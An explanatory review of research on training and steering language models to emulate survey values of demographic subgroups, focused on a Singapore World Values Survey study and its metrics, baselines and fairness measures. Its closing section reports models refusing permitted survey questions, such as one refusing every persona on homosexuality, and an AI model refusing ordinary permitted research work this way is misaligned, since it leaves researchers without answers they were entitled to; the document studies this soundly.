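Unlike a more detailed persona, which changes the prompt, supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers continue the model's training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Here, each input is a persona prompt with a survey question, and the output is the answer real members of the group gave. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training also helps a model represent subgroups missing from the training data. They chose Singapore because it has several large ethnic and religious communities.

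### From survey records to labels

The data came from 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the WVS. Tan and colleagues removed non-answers such as "don't know" and 20 questions with an unusual format, which left 214 questions. They divided the respondents into subgroups separately by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and by every pair of these attributes, and called each division a stratum. For example, the stratum of sex by age has 12 subgroups, such as women aged 25 to 34.

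A subgroup's answer to a question counted only if at least 30 members had answered it. This left 98 subgroups, the largest with 1,549 Chinese respondents and the smallest with just over 30 members. The rule excluded some communities entirely, such as Eurasians and Indian Protestants.

The label for each subgroup and question is the subgroup's most common answer, so it doesn't show how the group's answers were distributed. If 40 percent of a group choose 7 and 38 percent choose 3, the label is 7.

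In a small group, the label can also depend on a few people. If 12 of 30 members choose one option and 10 choose another, the label changes if two people switch from the first to the second. To check for this, Tan and colleagues compared each subgroup's size with the lead of its most popular answer over the runner-up. They found almost no correlation (−0.007) and concluded that small samples had not created the differences between subgroups. However, the same lead is less reliable in a smaller group. Ten percentage points is three people in a group of 30 and about 155 people among the Chinese respondents.

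### The Modal Diversity Score

Tan and colleagues measured disagreement between subgroups with a Modal Diversity Score, which they calculated for each question and stratum:

score = −Σ p(m) × log₂ p(m) / log₂(min(S, C))

Here p(m) is the share of subgroups whose modal answer is m, S is the number of subgroups in the stratum, and C is the number of answer options. The numerator is the entropy of the modal answers, and the denominator is the highest possible entropy. The score is 0 if all subgroups have the same modal answer and 1 if their modal answers are spread as evenly as possible.

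Question 241 asks how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor, from 1 to 10. The 12 subgroups by sex and age have four different modal answers:

| Modal answer | Subgroups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Women and men aged 25–34 | 2 |
| 7 | Women aged 16–24, 35–44 and 55–64; men aged 16–24, 45–54 and 55–64 | 6 |
| 8 | Women aged 45–54; men aged 35–44 | 2 |
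| 10 | Women and men aged 65 and over | 2 |

One answer has half of the subgroups and each of the other three has a sixth, so the entropy is (½ × log₂ 2) + 3 × (⅙ × log₂ 6) = 1.79. Dividing by log₂ 10 = 3.32 gives a score of 0.54. The question's average score over all ten strata is 0.722.

Religious values were the most divisive topic, with an average score of 0.318, followed by perceptions of science and technology at 0.292. Social capital and trust (0.084) and ethical values (0.109) were the least divisive. The average over all 214 questions was 0.187, which is lower than the 0.21 that a question with four options would score if 11 of 12 subgroups shared a modal answer. On 49 questions, every subgroup had the same modal answer.

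The score doesn't account for disagreement within subgroups or the distance between options. Tan and colleagues also ranked the topics by the average Wasserstein distance between the subgroups' full response distributions. Religious values were still the most divisive, but science and technology fell from second to tenth of 12 topics, about level with social trust. The two rankings have a correlation of just 0.09, so only religion's position deserves much confidence.

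### Seen and unseen combinations

The training data covered 50 subgroups, each with all 214 questions, for a total of 10,700 examples. The test data covered the other 48 subgroups, with 10,177 examples.

| Use | Strata | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sex; age; ethnicity; religion; sex by age; sex by ethnicity; sex by religion | 50 |
| Testing | Age by religion; age by ethnicity; ethnicity by religion | 48 |

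A model was therefore trained on the answers of Malays and of people aged 35 to 44, but tested on Malays aged 35 to 44. It was supposed to do well by combining what it had learned about the two attributes, which Tan and colleagues call compositional generalisation.

The researchers prompted the model to respond as "a typical Singaporean" with the stated attributes and to give only an option's number. They trained seven open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, three of them designed for Southeast Asia. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Each model went through the training data once, at a low learning rate, to reduce the risk of memorising it.

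The main measure was accuracy, the share of modal answers the model predicted correctly. The second was the normalised mean absolute error (NMAE), which also takes into account how far off a wrong answer is:

NMAE = (1/N) × Σ |prediction − modal answer| / (highest option − lowest option)

If a group's modal answer is 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model predicts 5, the error is 3/9 = 0.33 (lower is better). A prediction of 7 also counts as wrong for accuracy, but its error is only 0.11.

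### Accuracy before and after training

The table shows the results for the 48 unseen subgroups.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NMAE before | NMAE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 68.5% | 0.258 | 0.143 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 50.8% | 0.308 | 0.238 |
| SEA-LION-v3-8B | 53.0% | 64.2% | 0.222 | 0.158 |
| Phi-4-mini | 42.7% | 45.6% | 0.267 | 0.256 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2% | 66.1% | 0.243 | 0.157 |
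| Sailor2-8B | 35.6% | 72.0% | 0.332 | 0.125 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 44.0% | 69.6% | 0.256 | 0.135 |
| Average of the seven | 45.0% | 62.4% | 0.269 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1, not trained | 57.4% | – | 0.182 | – |

GPT-4.1, the best of the four OpenAI models tested, predicted only 57.4 percent of the modal answers. None of the four is recent. Training raised the seven small models' accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points, and five of them then outperformed GPT-4.1. Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model, went from last place to first. The gains differed greatly between models and were uneven across subgroups.

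Some of the improvement may come from fewer refusals. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B refused 4.9 percent of the test questions, mostly on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. After training, it refused none. If refusals counted as errors, answering those questions could account for much of its 6.6-point gain. Refusals were too rare in the other models to have this effect.

### From numbers to free text

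Tan and colleagues also asked the models to explain their views in a conversational style. The prompt still listed the survey's answer options, so the task was only partly open-ended. Another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, compared each response with one by GPT-4.1 and chose a winner on three criteria: how convincing the persona was, how well the response matched the subgroup's most common answer, and overall quality. It judged each pair in both orders. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a model equal to GPT-4.1 would score 50 percent.

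Training on numerical survey answers had little effect on what the models wrote. The average score for values rose by 2.2 percentage points and the overall score by 1.1, while the persona score fell by 0.6. Sailor2 accounted for more than half of the total gain on values, and the other six models gained an average of 1.2 points. Even Sailor2 scored only 42 percent on values, although it was almost 15 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 in the numerical test.

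To validate the judge, three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for at least five years assessed 100 comparisons. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one side chooses a winner and the other declares a tie.

| Criterion | Judge and humans | Between humans |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.631 | 0.605 |
| Persona | 0.318 | 0.388 |
| Overall | 0.568 | 0.552 |

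The judge agreed with the human assessors about values as much as the assessors agreed with one another. Neither the judge nor the assessors were consistent about personas, so the small drop in the persona score means little.

A good kappa for choosing the winner doesn't show that the judge can tell whether a response matches the survey. In one published example, the model answered as a Buddhist woman whether the government should have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. The subgroup's modal answer was "definitely should not". Both responses concluded that it "probably should", but the judge wrote that each aligned reasonably well with the modal answer.

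### Did the models learn to combine attributes?

The results have a simpler explanation than the one Tan and colleagues give, which is that models are "learning to synthesise a persona from its constituent demographic parts". A model could improve considerably by learning Singapore's usual answer to each question and ignoring the persona. The training and test sets contain the same 214 questions, so the models had already seen how 50 other Singaporean subgroups answered each test question. All 50 gave the same answer to 49 of the questions, and nearly all did on many others.

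After training, average accuracy was 63.9 percent for the subgroups in the training data and 62.4 percent for the unseen ones. A model that combines attributes well should have similar accuracy on both, but so should a model that does not use the attributes at all.

Some of the unseen subgroups were also nearly identical to subgroups used for training. Malay Muslims are a separate subgroup only in the test, but they make up 227 of the 236 Malay respondents in the training data. Indian Hindus make up 109 of the 111 Hindus. Six of the eight test subgroups that combine ethnicity and religion each make up at least 94 percent of a training subgroup, so the most common answers in the two groups should rarely differ. The 40 combinations that involve age are a better test.

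A baseline that gives the same answer for every persona would help separate the two explanations. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports one, but the Modal Diversity Scores allow a rough estimate of its error. If the subgroups' modal answers to a question have an entropy of H bits, always giving the most common one is wrong for at most a fraction H/2 of the subgroups. The average score is 0.187, so if no question has more than ten options, the average entropy is at most 0.187 × log₂ 10 = 0.62 bits, and the baseline is wrong for at most 31 percent of subgroups on average.

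A guess that ignored differences within each stratum would therefore be right at least 69 percent of the time on average. That is higher than the trained models' average of 62.4 percent and close to Sailor2's 72.0 percent. This calculation doesn't replace the missing baseline, because it covers all ten strata, not just the three in the test, and assumes that the most common modal answer in each stratum is already known. Still, it suggests that most of the trained models had not fully learned even Singapore's usual answers.

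Without the baseline, the 17.4-point gain shows that the models became better at predicting Singaporean answers, but not whether they became better at telling Singaporean subgroups apart. Testing the trained models with the persona removed or replaced would show how much their answers depend on it. It would also help to score the models only on cases where a subgroup's most common answer differs from the national one.

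*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) provides baselines of this kind for a related task. It uses 10,000 individual answers that WVS respondents in 12 countries gave to six questions excluded from training. A model must predict each answer from a description of the respondent's demographics and general values.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to the question across all countries | 52.6% |
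| GPT-4o, without survey training | 52.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, before survey training | 49.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B, after survey training | 57.9% |
| Most common answer in each country | 63.2% |

The best trained model, with an accuracy of 57.9 percent, did worse than a rule that predicts the most common answer in each person's country. The rule had an advantage because Ziaei calculated the most common answers from the test data, but the comparison still makes the model's accuracy much less impressive.

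Survey training also made the answers less varied. The standard deviation of Tulu's answers fell from 64 to 50 percent of the standard deviation of human answers, and for Nigeria it was only 11 percent. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, while Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 out of 10. GPT-4o did the same without survey training, so the training was not the only cause.

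### What other interventions change

Fine-tuning on modal answers is one of several ways to change a model's values. The alternatives differ in what they change and what data they need.

| Intervention | What it changes | Data it needs | Groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on modal answers | The model's weights | One answer per subgroup and question | Subgroups |
| Training on response distributions | The model's weights | The share of each group choosing each option | Subgroups and countries |
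| Targeted fine-tuning | The model's weights | Survey answers from the groups the model fits worst | Subgroups |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | Questions, statements of each country's norms, and a model to score responses | Countries |
| Activation steering | The model's internal state while it answers | Pairs of contrasting responses, and a target position for each country | Countries |

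### Training on full distributions

Training on each group's most common answer teaches a model to give one answer per group. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce the share of a group choosing each option. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's probabilities. Suppose a group splits 70 to 30 between two options. A model that gives them 90 and 10 percent has a divergence of 0.22 bits, and one that gives them 50 percent each has a divergence of 0.12 bits. Both are off by 20 percentage points, but the measure penalises the overconfident model more.

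The training data contained 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and the answers of 22 subgroups. The researchers tested four models on questions that were not in the training data, including some from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the human answers was 32 to 42 percent lower after training than with the best prompt for each model. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 46 percent, which the published distances don't support. For Llama-3-70B on one test set, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Sampling error alone would produce a distance of about 0.031, so a substantial gap remained.

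Suh and colleagues also ran a check that the Singapore study lacks. They named one group in the prompt and compared the model's answers with another group's survey answers. If the model uses the group's name, the match should worsen as the two groups become less alike. Before training, Llama-2-7B showed no such pattern for levels of education. Afterwards it did, even though four of the six levels were not in the training data. A model that had learned only the average American's answers could not show this pattern, so the result is stronger evidence that training can teach a model to distinguish subgroups. However, the check covers one attribute at a time, and the researchers leave combinations of attributes as an open question.

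In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to countries in the WVS. Seven models improved substantially, including on countries and questions not used in training. Even the best simulations contained systematic errors, and Cao and colleagues advise against using language models to simulate survey distributions for now.

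Having the full distribution does not keep a model's answers varied if the training objective favours a single answer. Ziaei rewarded a model for each answer in proportion to its popularity in the respondent's country. Under this reward, a model scores best on average by always picking the most popular answer. Accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 percent, but the spread of the model's answers fell from 73 to 21 percent of the spread in human answers.

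### Retraining on the worst-fitting groups

Training on every group may be unnecessary if a model's largest errors are limited to a few groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with those of 63 subgroups in the United States, Slovakia and China on one question, the importance of God. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, often gave noncommittal answers. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 out of 10 in 90 percent of its answers, while 37 percent of the real group chose 10.

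The researchers fine-tuned the model on other survey answers from the five subgroups it fitted worst. This took fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The model's average distance from the human answers fell by 16.8 percent, and the fit improved for all five subgroups. But the five worst-fitting subgroups were now entirely different, with older Chinese people replacing older Americans. Perhaps the model now gave more religious answers for every subgroup, which would improve the fit for Americans and worsen it for the more secular Chinese. Because the researchers tested only one question, we can't tell whether other values would shift in the same way.

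### Rewarding agreement with norms

Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct answer for every example. Reinforcement learning instead scores responses the model writes itself and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) based the score on statements such as "family is very important in my life", derived from each country's most common answers to 62 WVS questions. GPT-4o-mini assigned +1 if the response supported a relevant statement, −1 if the response contradicted one and 0 otherwise. These scores agreed with human labels on 81 percent of 101 responses about Chinese norms.

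Zhao and colleagues trained one small Qwen model jointly for nine countries and compared its answer distributions with the WVS. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 72.5 before training, 79.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 82.8 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler method, produced most of the improvement. The norms and the test come from the same survey, so the result provides little evidence about values that the survey doesn't cover. Because each norm is a country's most common answer, a response that expresses a widespread minority view can lose points.

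### Steering a model's internal state

Activation steering requires no retraining. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for pairs of contrasting responses, such as a traditional and a secular choice in the same dilemma, and average the differences. The result is a steering vector, v, which they add to the activations, h, when the model answers a new question:

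h′ = h + αv

The number α controls the strength of the change, and a negative value reverses its direction.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used this method to move three small models towards the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Combining steering with a detailed country persona brought the models closer on average than either did alone. However, steering along one axis of the map also moved the models along the other, by 72 to 81 percent as much. The two axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47, so some of this coupling is realistic. The coupling still makes it hard to correct a model that is too secular but already has the right level of self-expression.

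Steering can also appear to change a model's judgement when it mainly changes which answer letter the model favours. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors to change how models judge behaviour, with the options A, B and C standing for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". They then kept the vectors but reassigned the letters. In all five new arrangements, steering favoured the original letter more than the intended judgement, and in one it had almost no effect on the judgement. On another dataset of social judgements, however, steering followed the meaning of the options rather than their letters.

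Dang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by building their vectors from the text of the options and randomly assigning the letters A and B in the test. But they measured values only by which letter the model chose. Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice and free-text tests of steering can lead to different conclusions, so a model that has moved closer to Vietnam on the map may not express more Vietnamese values when it writes advice.

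## Whether accuracy is fair across subgroups

Training can make a model more accurate on average and still leave some groups poorly represented. Fairness here can concern either whose values a model's default answers resemble or whose values the model can emulate when given a persona prompt.

A model could accurately represent groups with different values only by emulating each one separately. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another agree with a statement. A model that agrees half the time by default is 30 points from both groups, and moving closer to one would move it further from the other. With a persona prompt for each group, it could match both.

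### Whose values the default answers resemble

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. Every group's answers were closer to the general population's than any model's default answers were. The models trained only on internet text best matched people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. All nine models poorly matched people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent worshippers.

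Santurkar and colleagues also tested how well models could emulate 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Naming a group in the prompt brought most models' answers closer to that group's, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. These models have long been superseded.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* examines the defaults of ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4. Three researchers at Ghent University compared them with 50,116 people in 30 countries who took the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model 47 questions in English, 20 times each, and kept its most common answer. For each respondent and question, they calculated:

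fit = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

They then averaged the fit over the questions that all ten models had answered.

| Groups compared (better fit first) | Difference in average fit |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

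On a question with 11 options, a difference of 0.09 is about one step on the scale, and 0.01 is about a tenth of a step. The models also fitted more educated people and less religious people better. The pattern by age varied between models.

Results might differ between countries only because their populations do, for example if one has more graduates. To check, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of 15 attributes, including education, income, occupation and religion. The differences between countries barely changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

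Country alone explained between 7.3 percent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in fit between individuals, which was about as much as all 15 attributes together, or more. Combining country with the attributes raised the share to between 27.8 and 42.8 percent. But for most models, country explained much less on the 21 questions about Schwartz's basic values. The wider set of questions includes opinions on climate change and European unification, for example, which may depend more on national politics and media.

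The measure of fit also favours models that choose the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always chose 5 would average a fit of 0.75, and one that always chose 10 would average 0.55. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tend to choose the midpoint, have the highest average scores. The researchers found that some groups' preference for extreme answers did not explain the main differences in fit, though it may have contributed to the differences for these two models.

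### Whose values a persona can emulate

For Singapore, Tan and colleagues conclude that models emulate young, male, Chinese and Christian personas best. The table shows the average accuracy of their seven small models for some single-attribute groups, before and after training on subgroups' most common survey answers.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 44.8% | 65.8% |
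| Women | 44.5% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 66.6% |
| Indian | 44.6% | 66.2% |
| Malay | 41.1% | 60.9% |
| Protestant | 50.7% | 66.7% |
| Muslim | 45.1% | 62.6% |
| Buddhist | 43.4% | 62.8% |
| Aged 16–24 | 47.5% | 65.2% |
| Aged 35–44 | 43.3% | 62.8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 45.1% | 61.5% |

These figures support some parts of the conclusion better than others. The advantage for Protestants was clear before training, but the advantage for men was only 0.3 percentage points. Chinese personas did better than Malay ones but not better than Indian ones. The youngest age group had the highest accuracy, but the group aged 35 to 44, not the oldest, had the lowest.

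After training, accuracy was 2.0 points higher for men than for women, and the gap between Chinese and Malay personas had grown from 3.0 to 5.7 points. That gap may have grown partly because Chinese respondents make up 77 percent of the sample. Their most common answer is usually also the most common in Singapore, so a model that mainly learned the national answers would improve most for Chinese personas. This doesn't by itself explain why Indian personas gained almost as much.

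### Why the verdict depends on the metric

Tan and colleagues used two measures of disparity:

normalised range = (highest score − lowest score) / highest score

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the scores / average score

The normalised range depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring subgroups. If it is 0.25, the lowest score is 25 percent below the highest. The coefficient of variation uses every subgroup's score. Both measures are ratios, so they have no units.

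The researchers calculated each measure for both accuracy and error size (normalised mean absolute error). The table shows the averages for subgroups that were not in the training data.

| Disparity between subgroups | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised range, accuracy | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| Normalised range, error size | 0.280 | 0.336 |
| Coefficient of variation, accuracy | 0.078 | 0.054 |
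| Coefficient of variation, error size | 0.094 | 0.116 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the accuracy gap but widened the gap in error size. They suggest that training reduced errors most for subgroups whose values already fitted the models' biases.

The scores for the 13 subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models, show why this conclusion depends on using ratios.

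| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 48.9% | 67.7% |
| Lowest accuracy | 38.1% | 55.2% |
| Absolute accuracy gap | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Normalised range, accuracy | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Largest error | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Smallest error | 0.232 | 0.145 |
| Absolute gap in error size | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Normalised range, error size | 0.26 | 0.33 |

In absolute terms, the results are the opposite of what the ratios suggest. The accuracy gap grew, and the gap in error size shrank.

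This happens because the normalised range divides the gap between groups by a number that training raised for accuracy and lowered for error. Suppose two groups have accuracies of 40 and 50 percent and both gain 20 points. The gap stays at 10 points, but the normalised range falls from 0.20 to 0.14. If their errors are 0.30 and 0.25 and both fall by 0.10, the gap stays at 0.05, but the normalised range rises from 0.17 to 0.25. Equal improvements in both groups therefore make the model look fairer when measured by accuracy and less fair by error size.

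If all 13 subgroups had improved by the average amount, the normalised range would have fallen to 0.16 for accuracy and risen to 0.39 for error size. The actual ranges were 0.18 and 0.33, so training left accuracy slightly less equal across subgroups, and error size more equal, than uniform improvement would have.

The results are mostly similar for the other two sets of test subgroups, one defined by age and religion and the other by ethnicity and religion. The absolute gap in error size also shrank for both, from 0.107 to 0.078 for age and religion and from 0.043 to 0.034 for ethnicity and religion. The absolute accuracy gap shrank for ethnicity and religion, from 6.1 to 4.9 points, but grew for age and religion, from 10.3 to 12.6 points.

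Even counting wrong answers instead of right ones can reverse the result. Across the 13 subgroups, the normalised range of the share of right answers falls from 0.22 to 0.18, but for the same answers, the normalised range of the share of wrong answers rises from 0.17 to 0.28.

A ratio alone is therefore weak evidence that training made a model more or less fair. The absolute gap is easier to interpret because it is the number of extra mistakes the model makes per 100 questions for the worst-served group. That group's own accuracy also matters. Malays aged 55 to 64 had the lowest accuracy after training, but it had still risen from 39.7 to 55.2 percent.

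### Small groups and noisy gaps

Some of the measured disparity may also be chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity are too high on average, because random errors make groups look more different than they are. For the variance between groups:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' scores

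Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst groups, because the highest score is likely to be partly good luck and the lowest partly bad luck. In the Singapore test, an accuracy of 60 percent on 214 questions has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If 13 groups had the same true accuracy and independent errors of this size, the highest and lowest scores would still be about 11 points apart on average. The real noise is smaller, because the subgroups answer the same questions and often share the same correct answer. But the disparity figures have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much smaller.

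The correct answers are also less certain for small groups, so even a good model may score lower on them. In the age-by-ethnicity test, each Malay or Indian subgroup has between 37 and 56 respondents, while each Chinese subgroup has between 113 and 308. Combining the ages gives larger groups, which partly tests whether small samples explain the lower scores. Before training, Malay personas as a whole still did worse than Chinese ones, but Indian personas did not, so noise may explain much of the Indian personas' apparent disadvantage in the smaller subgroups.

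Leaving out small groups makes the results less noisy but hides how well the model serves those groups. Lum and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the noise from the measured variance. When they resample the data to calculate confidence intervals, they also subtract an estimate of the noise that resampling adds. In their example with income data, the usual measures showed statistically significant disparities between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

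*Beyond the Mean* (2026) tests a survey simulator within American subgroups. Agreement between simulated and human data, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. The researchers call this difference only suggestive because the subgroups are small, which makes the estimates noisy.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Tan and colleagues trained on the same number of examples from every subgroup, but accuracy still differed between subgroups. They propose using more examples from disadvantaged subgroups or adding a penalty for disparity to the training objective, but they tested neither. When Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained a model on the subgroups it fitted worst, its fit to those subgroups improved, but other subgroups then had the worst fit.

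There is more evidence on reweighting in reinforcement learning. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses controlled data to show that training on averaged preferences leaves minority preference groups poorly served. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, try to prevent this by giving more weight to groups that the model has fitted badly so far:

weight of group g ∝ exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1)

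Here h_g is a running average of the group's past scores, from 0 to 1, so the weights change as the scores do. If two groups have averages of 0.70 and 0.80, the first gets 73 percent of the weight and the second gets 27 percent.

The researchers trained three small models on opinion data from different countries and from American demographic groups. Their reweighting method raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent compared with equal weights. In most tests it also gave a higher average score than training only on the worst-served group. An exception was the smallest model on the American data, which averaged 0.780 with reweighting and 0.823 when trained only on the worst-served group.

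This is encouraging evidence for reweighting, but it concerns default answers. The model learns a single set of answers for all groups, without persona prompts, so it can only find a compromise between groups that disagree. The targets were another model's predictions of each group's answers, and these predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others.

A penalty for disparity could also make results more equal by making some of them worse. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports a test in which training only on the worst-served group scored 0.99 on an index of equality, compared with 0.97 for a method that considered all groups. But the worst-served group's score was lower, at 0.28 instead of 0.31. A developer who looked only at the index would have chosen the method that served this group less well.

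### Minorities within a group

A model can be equally accurate across subgroups and still leave out people who disagree with their own group. Because only the most common answer counts as correct, a model with perfect accuracy might never express a view that nearly half the group holds. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may silence such minorities.

In an extreme case, Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. The model shows almost none of the disagreement among Democrats, though it would seem highly representative of them if judged only by the most common answer.

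One reply is to train the model on the full distribution of responses, as Suh and colleagues did for American subgroups. This gives a minority view a share of the model's answers, although it's uncertain how large that share should be in a small group. A distribution also doesn't show who the dissenters are. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* points out that they may have something in common that no standard category captures.

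The most common answer is useful for identifying the most widespread view in a group, but it is a poor target for a simulated population, whose members should disagree about as often as the real people do.

### Treating identity as destiny

A related objection is that demographic prompts encourage models to treat group membership as if it determined a person's beliefs. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this on four models, using the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. It compared how much of the variation in answers a demographic attribute explained among real and simulated people. In one case, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers. Nearly every combination of question and attribute showed some exaggeration, and using larger models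 did not reduce it.

This is consistent with the finding that simulated people are too alike. The share of variation that an attribute explains is the variation between groups divided by the total variation, so it rises if members of the same group become more alike. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.25 points on average, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains 1.5 percent of the variation. If the standard deviation within the groups falls to 0.1, the same difference explains 61 percent.

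The models also exaggerated the differences between groups, so loss of variation is only part of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to choose which group to target, the gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and the choice was wrong in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that a model can seem to shrink or exaggerate group differences depending on whether researchers read its probabilities or collect complete answers. Models also rarely reproduced which groups resemble one another. A simulation can therefore show the right amount of difference between groups overall but be wrong about which groups differ.

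Tan and colleagues reply that demographic categories are a practical simplification, and that their personas describe a group's most common preferences, not any individual's experience. This is a reasonable defence of estimates about groups, but it doesn't justify an assistant that assumes a Malay user shares the most common Malay view. The Ghent results also suggest caution about individuals, since country and 15 other attributes together explained less than half of the variation in fit for every model. Fit is not the same as a person's values, but people who look identical in a persona prompt could still differ considerably.

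### Refusals and contested views

Safety training encourages models to decline some contested questions, which means they can represent groups less completely. Before training on survey answers, Llama-3.2-3B refused for all 98 Singaporean subgroups to answer whether homosexuality is justifiable. This treated every persona alike, but it left no answers to a question on which people's religious and moral views can differ sharply.

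Refusals can also hide differences in how well the models' default answers fit each group. In the Ghent study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8 percent for Mistral Large to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The main analysis left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. If conservative respondents disagree with the models most on these questions, leaving them out makes the gap in fit between conservative and liberal groups look smaller than it is.

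Tan and colleagues counted any reply without a usable number as a refusal, so a refusal doesn't always reflect caution about a sensitive subject. Sailor2, for example, gave no usable number when asked how often the persona used a mobile phone. Training eliminated refusals in both Sailor2 and Llama-3.2-3B, which helps with survey simulation. But the researchers warn that people could use models with this ability to produce targeted propaganda or fake support within a community.

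Declining to endorse a view is different from declining to report that people hold it. A model could refuse to endorse a husband beating his wife and still report what share of a group considers it justifiable. This would represent the disagreement without recommending either side, provided the model has reliable survey data for the group. It would not satisfy a researcher who needs simulated individuals to answer in the first person, because some of them would have to express the view the model refuses to endorse.
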